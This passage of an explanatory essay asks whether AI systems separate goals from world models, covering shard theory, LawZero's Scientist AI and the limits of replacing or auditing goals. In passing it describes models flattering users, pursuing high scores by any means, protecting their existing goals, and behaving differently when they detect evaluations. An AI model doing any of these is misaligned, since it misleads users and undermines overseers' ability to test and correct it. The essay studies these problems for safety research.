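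Taylor also cites logical induction, an algorithm that estimates the probability of mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. Some statements have no proof or disproof, so computation can't settle them, yet the market keeps adjusting their prices to fit the others. These estimates are unlike values, which are supposed to stay fixed, and unlike beliefs, which are supposed to converge on one answer. The example shows that a reasoner can have such states, but not that a goal like making paperclips must be one of them.

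Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, objects in a 2025 essay on intelligent agency that expected utility theory treats goals and beliefs as totally separate. He writes that in practice agents represent both using the same concepts, so changing the concepts changes both. This claim is narrower than the claim that goals and beliefs are the same states. In Anscombe's example, a change in the meaning of "butter" would affect both the shopper's list and the detective's, but the two lists would still have different uses.

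Ngo praises active inference for treating goals as beliefs that are hard to change, but his own sketch of a theory treats goals and beliefs differently. He pictures a mind as a coalition of smaller agents that bet on predictions, bid for control of actions and vote on values. One reason to treat predictions and values differently is that observations can settle a bet about what will happen, but nothing comparable settles a disagreement about values. Another is that a subagent can profit by predicting one part of a complex plan, but a subagent that wants the plan to succeed has to coordinate every part. The whole mind's "beliefs" are the prices in the betting market, and its "goals" are the outcome of the vote. If minds work like this, their goals and beliefs have separate functions even though no single part contains either.

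### Entangled by default

*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), from Conjecture, an AI company that works on safety, defends the stronger claim that people's values, beliefs and ways of deciding are entangled by default. In its example, someone has an idea for a tool, and a colleague questions whether it has a clear use and whether there is a better way to do the same thing. The person's view of the idea mixes claims about the world with a liking for it because it is their own. They can separate the factual question from their pride, but this takes effort and only works for the case at hand. An hour later, the same person may still dismiss sound data from a political opponent.

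The usual alternative treats people's beliefs and values as separate and adds a correction for each known bias. Conjecture treats the growing number of corrections as a reason for suspicion. But the entanglement view also needs extra detail to explain why political loyalty distorts someone's view of crime figures but not of train times. A wish can also influence a belief without being the same state. To say that a gardener misreads the forecast because she hopes for sun, we have to distinguish the hope from the misreading.

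AI systems need not have pride, but training can produce something similar. A language model rewarded for pleasing users may praise a poor idea. This could come from a distorted judgement of the idea, which would support Conjecture's picture, or from an accurate judgement that doesn't appear in the answer. Separating values from beliefs may also take less effort for an AI system than for a person. A developer can remove the author's name from a proposal and have the model assess it a hundred times, which few colleagues would agree to do. If people fail to separate the two mainly because it is tiring, we shouldn't assume that AI systems will fail as often.

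### Shard theory

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. In an example from *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a friend's smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Over time, these thoughts become a friendship shard.

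A simple shard resembles the hen's food call. In an example from an overview of *Shard Theory*, a baby reaches for a bright red disk, which turns out to be a lollipop, and the sweet taste strengthens the baby's tendency to reach for it. The state that registers the disk also starts the reach, and the baby may not use that state for anything else.

More developed shards differ in that they can share a world model. An essay that asks whether shard theory is true of humans describes a baby who learns to grab a juice pouch, move around to find it, and model where it might be. A different shard could then use that model to avoid the place where the juice spilled. On this theory, a person's values are spread across many contexts but can draw on the same knowledge. An engineer who wanted to remove an AI system's interest in juice would have to find many separate influences, but might be able to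 remove them without damaging what the system knows about juice.

Supporters think the theory may apply to AI because developers also train AI systems by reinforcement. The comparison with a child's learning is better than the comparison with evolution. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a generation of animals dies, everything they learned individually is lost. A chick needs an inherited response to its mother's call partly because it can't inherit her knowledge of where food is. Developers can copy everything a network has learned into its successor, so AI systems have less need for such built-in responses.

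Even the comparison with children is loose, because a baby gets rewards from birth, while its model of the world is still poor, whereas a language model usually learns to predict a huge amount of text before anyone rewards its replies. Any values the rewards produce can build on what the model learned from the text, so they need not start as simple reflexes like reaching for a red disk.

Shards might also merge into fewer, more general goals, which would leave an auditor fewer places to search. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo recalls his earlier argument that the goals of increasingly intelligent AIs will become more systematic. He adds that this might not happen, because an AI may protect the goals it already has.

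### Why changing goals favour separation

The best reason to expect separation is that a system can reuse one world model for many goals, which is more efficient than storing a set of moves for each. A general-purpose AI system may get thousands of different tasks in a day. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must contain accurate predictions in some form. Users supply each task as an input, so the system has to be able to change its task while keeping its knowledge.

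Animals face less pressure to separate goals from world models because they have only a few permanent needs. AI systems have more memory, which makes storing responses easier, but they also have to learn each response, and for a new task there may be no examples to learn from. They can usually think for longer than a mouse can when a hawk attacks, but computing time costs money, so developers have a motive to train quick answers where they can.

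However, reuse favours separating only what varied during training. Suppose trainers send a robot to a different room each day but always penalise it for crossing a certain rug. The robot has to keep its destination separate from its map because the destination changes, but it has no such reason to separate the rule about the rug. It could store the rug as impassable, like a wall. If it did, it would still go the long way round after someone withdrew the rule, and anyone who used its map to find the shortest route would get the wrong answer.

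This weakens the argument where it matters most for safety. An aim that worries an auditor, such as getting high scores by any means, could have been useful throughout training even as the requested tasks changed. A system's skill at new requests shows that it can switch tasks, but is poor evidence that it represents a constant aim separately from its world model.

Engineers can build in the separation instead of relying on training to produce it. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent with a learned world model, a cost module that scores predicted situations, and an actor module that searches for actions with a low cost. Designers fix one part of the cost module, and another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. Even this modular design has a learned part that can retain an old goal. If the designers changed the fixed part, the critic would keep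 predicting costs based on the old version until they retrained it.

### An AI that only predicts

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, want to build a very capable predictor with no goals to separate from its world model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced this proposal, called Scientist AI, which combines a world model that generates theories with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain the reasoning behind it in *The Scientist AI* (2026). They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, and aim to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

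Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three main measures:

1. **Attributing claims.** Before training, the sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote it. Whether the Earth is flat becomes an unknown for the system to estimate. Text in which someone wants power likewise becomes evidence about that person, and the system has less reason to imitate it.
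2. **Training without consequences.** The system learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. No part of its training depends on what happens after people use its answers.
3. **Acting through separate code.** Ordinary code, which people can inspect, decides what to ask the predictor and what to do with the answers. It withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

A forecast can still affect what it describes. Suppose that announcing a probability q of a run on a bank makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8q. The only accurate announcement is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. Another bank might have two accurate forecasts, a low one that reassures its customers and a high one that makes them panic. The choice between them changes how likely a run is, and accuracy can't be the basis for choosing because both are accurate. The forecast therefore also acts as a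 directive, much as predictions move the body in some versions of predictive processing.

Bengio and colleagues would leave that choice to surrounding code that follows explicit rules. During training, people would ask the predictor only what would happen *if* it gave a certain answer. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

Could training produce a predictor with hidden goals anyway? Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the danger:

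probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping possible predictors by their performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of training a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards those errors for their effects.

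Nobody has measured either number for a real system, and C seems harder to be confident about. Thousands of coordinated errors could come from one small mechanism in the network, and training might favour that mechanism if it also improved ordinary predictions. Taylor similarly warns that designs with separate beliefs and values can end up running a process with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues respond that such a process would still have to produce a rare pattern of errors, which is reassuring only if C is small. They also list requirements for the step that attributes claims, but don't give a finished algorithm.

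LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor. But people want agents, and Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Bengio has extended the design to agents and believes it keeps its safety guarantees. Critics think the design may arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most such proposals differ significantly from how developers train leading models.

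Separate parts may also work less well together. A reader raised this objection to *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on splitting agency into components. An advanced agent plans how to find things out, and what is worth finding out depends on its goals and abilities. The reader argued that parts that developed together would therefore tend to outperform parts from different sources, but couldn't say by how much.

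### Having both

The best reason to expect both arrangements in one system comes from animals. Rats kept their separate knowledge of levers and food after pressing the lever had become a habit.

Some AI training methods deliberately turn plans into stored responses. MuZero uses its world model to search for good moves, and its training then teaches the network to suggest those moves immediately. Developers also train language models on answers that a model reached by long reasoning, so that the models can give similar answers with less reasoning. The original reasoning may have used a separate goal and world model, but the stored response would not change by itself if the goal changed.

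Almost any result fits this position. If a system adapts to a new goal, that can be explained by planning, and if it doesn't, that can be explained by a learned response. To be testable, the position has to predict when each will happen. The animal experiments suggest that responses to situations that were common in training should be the most likely to persist after the goal changes. If systems use stored responses partly because they lack time, they should also follow a new goal better when they have longer to reason. If neither prediction held for AI systems, the comparison with habits would lose most of its value.

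It is hard to say how much of an AI system's behaviour such responses would control. The system gets far more practice than any rat, which should strengthen them. But it may also plan more accurately and for longer than a rat, which would make them less useful.

### Changing or reading a goal

If a system's goals and world model were thoroughly mixed, the plan to find its goal and replace it would fail, as it would in the cheaper robot. Failing to find a goal would also be weak evidence that the system had none, because a system made only of rules for action can pursue an outcome very effectively.

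If a system has both arrangements, replacing the goal works in part. Suppose an engineer correctly replaces the goal that a system plans with, and the system plans 99% of its steps. It takes the other 1% from stored responses that still serve the old goal. In a task of 50 steps, the chance that at least one step serves the old goal is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.4

This assumes that the steps are independent. Many such steps would be harmless, like picking up a key nobody needs, but deleting a file might not be.

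Reading a system's goal has the same limits. An auditor who finds an acceptable goal has learned what the system plans for, but not what its stored responses do. The auditor also has to check again after further training, because a change in the system's concepts could change what the goal amounts to, as Taylor's argument suggests. Finding narrower states can still help. For example, researchers could distinguish a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its tendency to refuse without finding a goal that explained both.

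Two other approaches depend less on how a system stores its aims. Developers can retrain it on examples of the behaviour they want, which can change both plans and stored responses, but the new behaviour may not carry over to situations unlike the examples. Developers can also use a separate system to check each proposed action before allowing it, which is one use LawZero intends for its predictor. This check doesn't require information about why an agent proposed an action, but the separate system must be able to identify harmful actions.

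Similarly, tests of behaviour under changed goals remain useful because a system's behaviour reflects both its plans and its stored responses. Following the method of the experiments with spoiled food, a tester can give the system a new goal, withhold any feedback that would let it correct itself during the test, and count the actions that still serve the old goal. Comparing familiar situations with unfamiliar ones, and short reasoning with long, would also help show where stored responses take over.

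A good result warrants caution. If 1% of a system's responses still served the old goal, 300 randomly chosen tests would miss all of them about 5% of the time, and as shown earlier, even 1% can matter over a long task. The tests also have to resemble the situations the system will meet in use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, so a system with an aim of its own might follow the new goal only during the test. Evidence from inside the system is most useful for detecting this, even if that evidence is incomplete.
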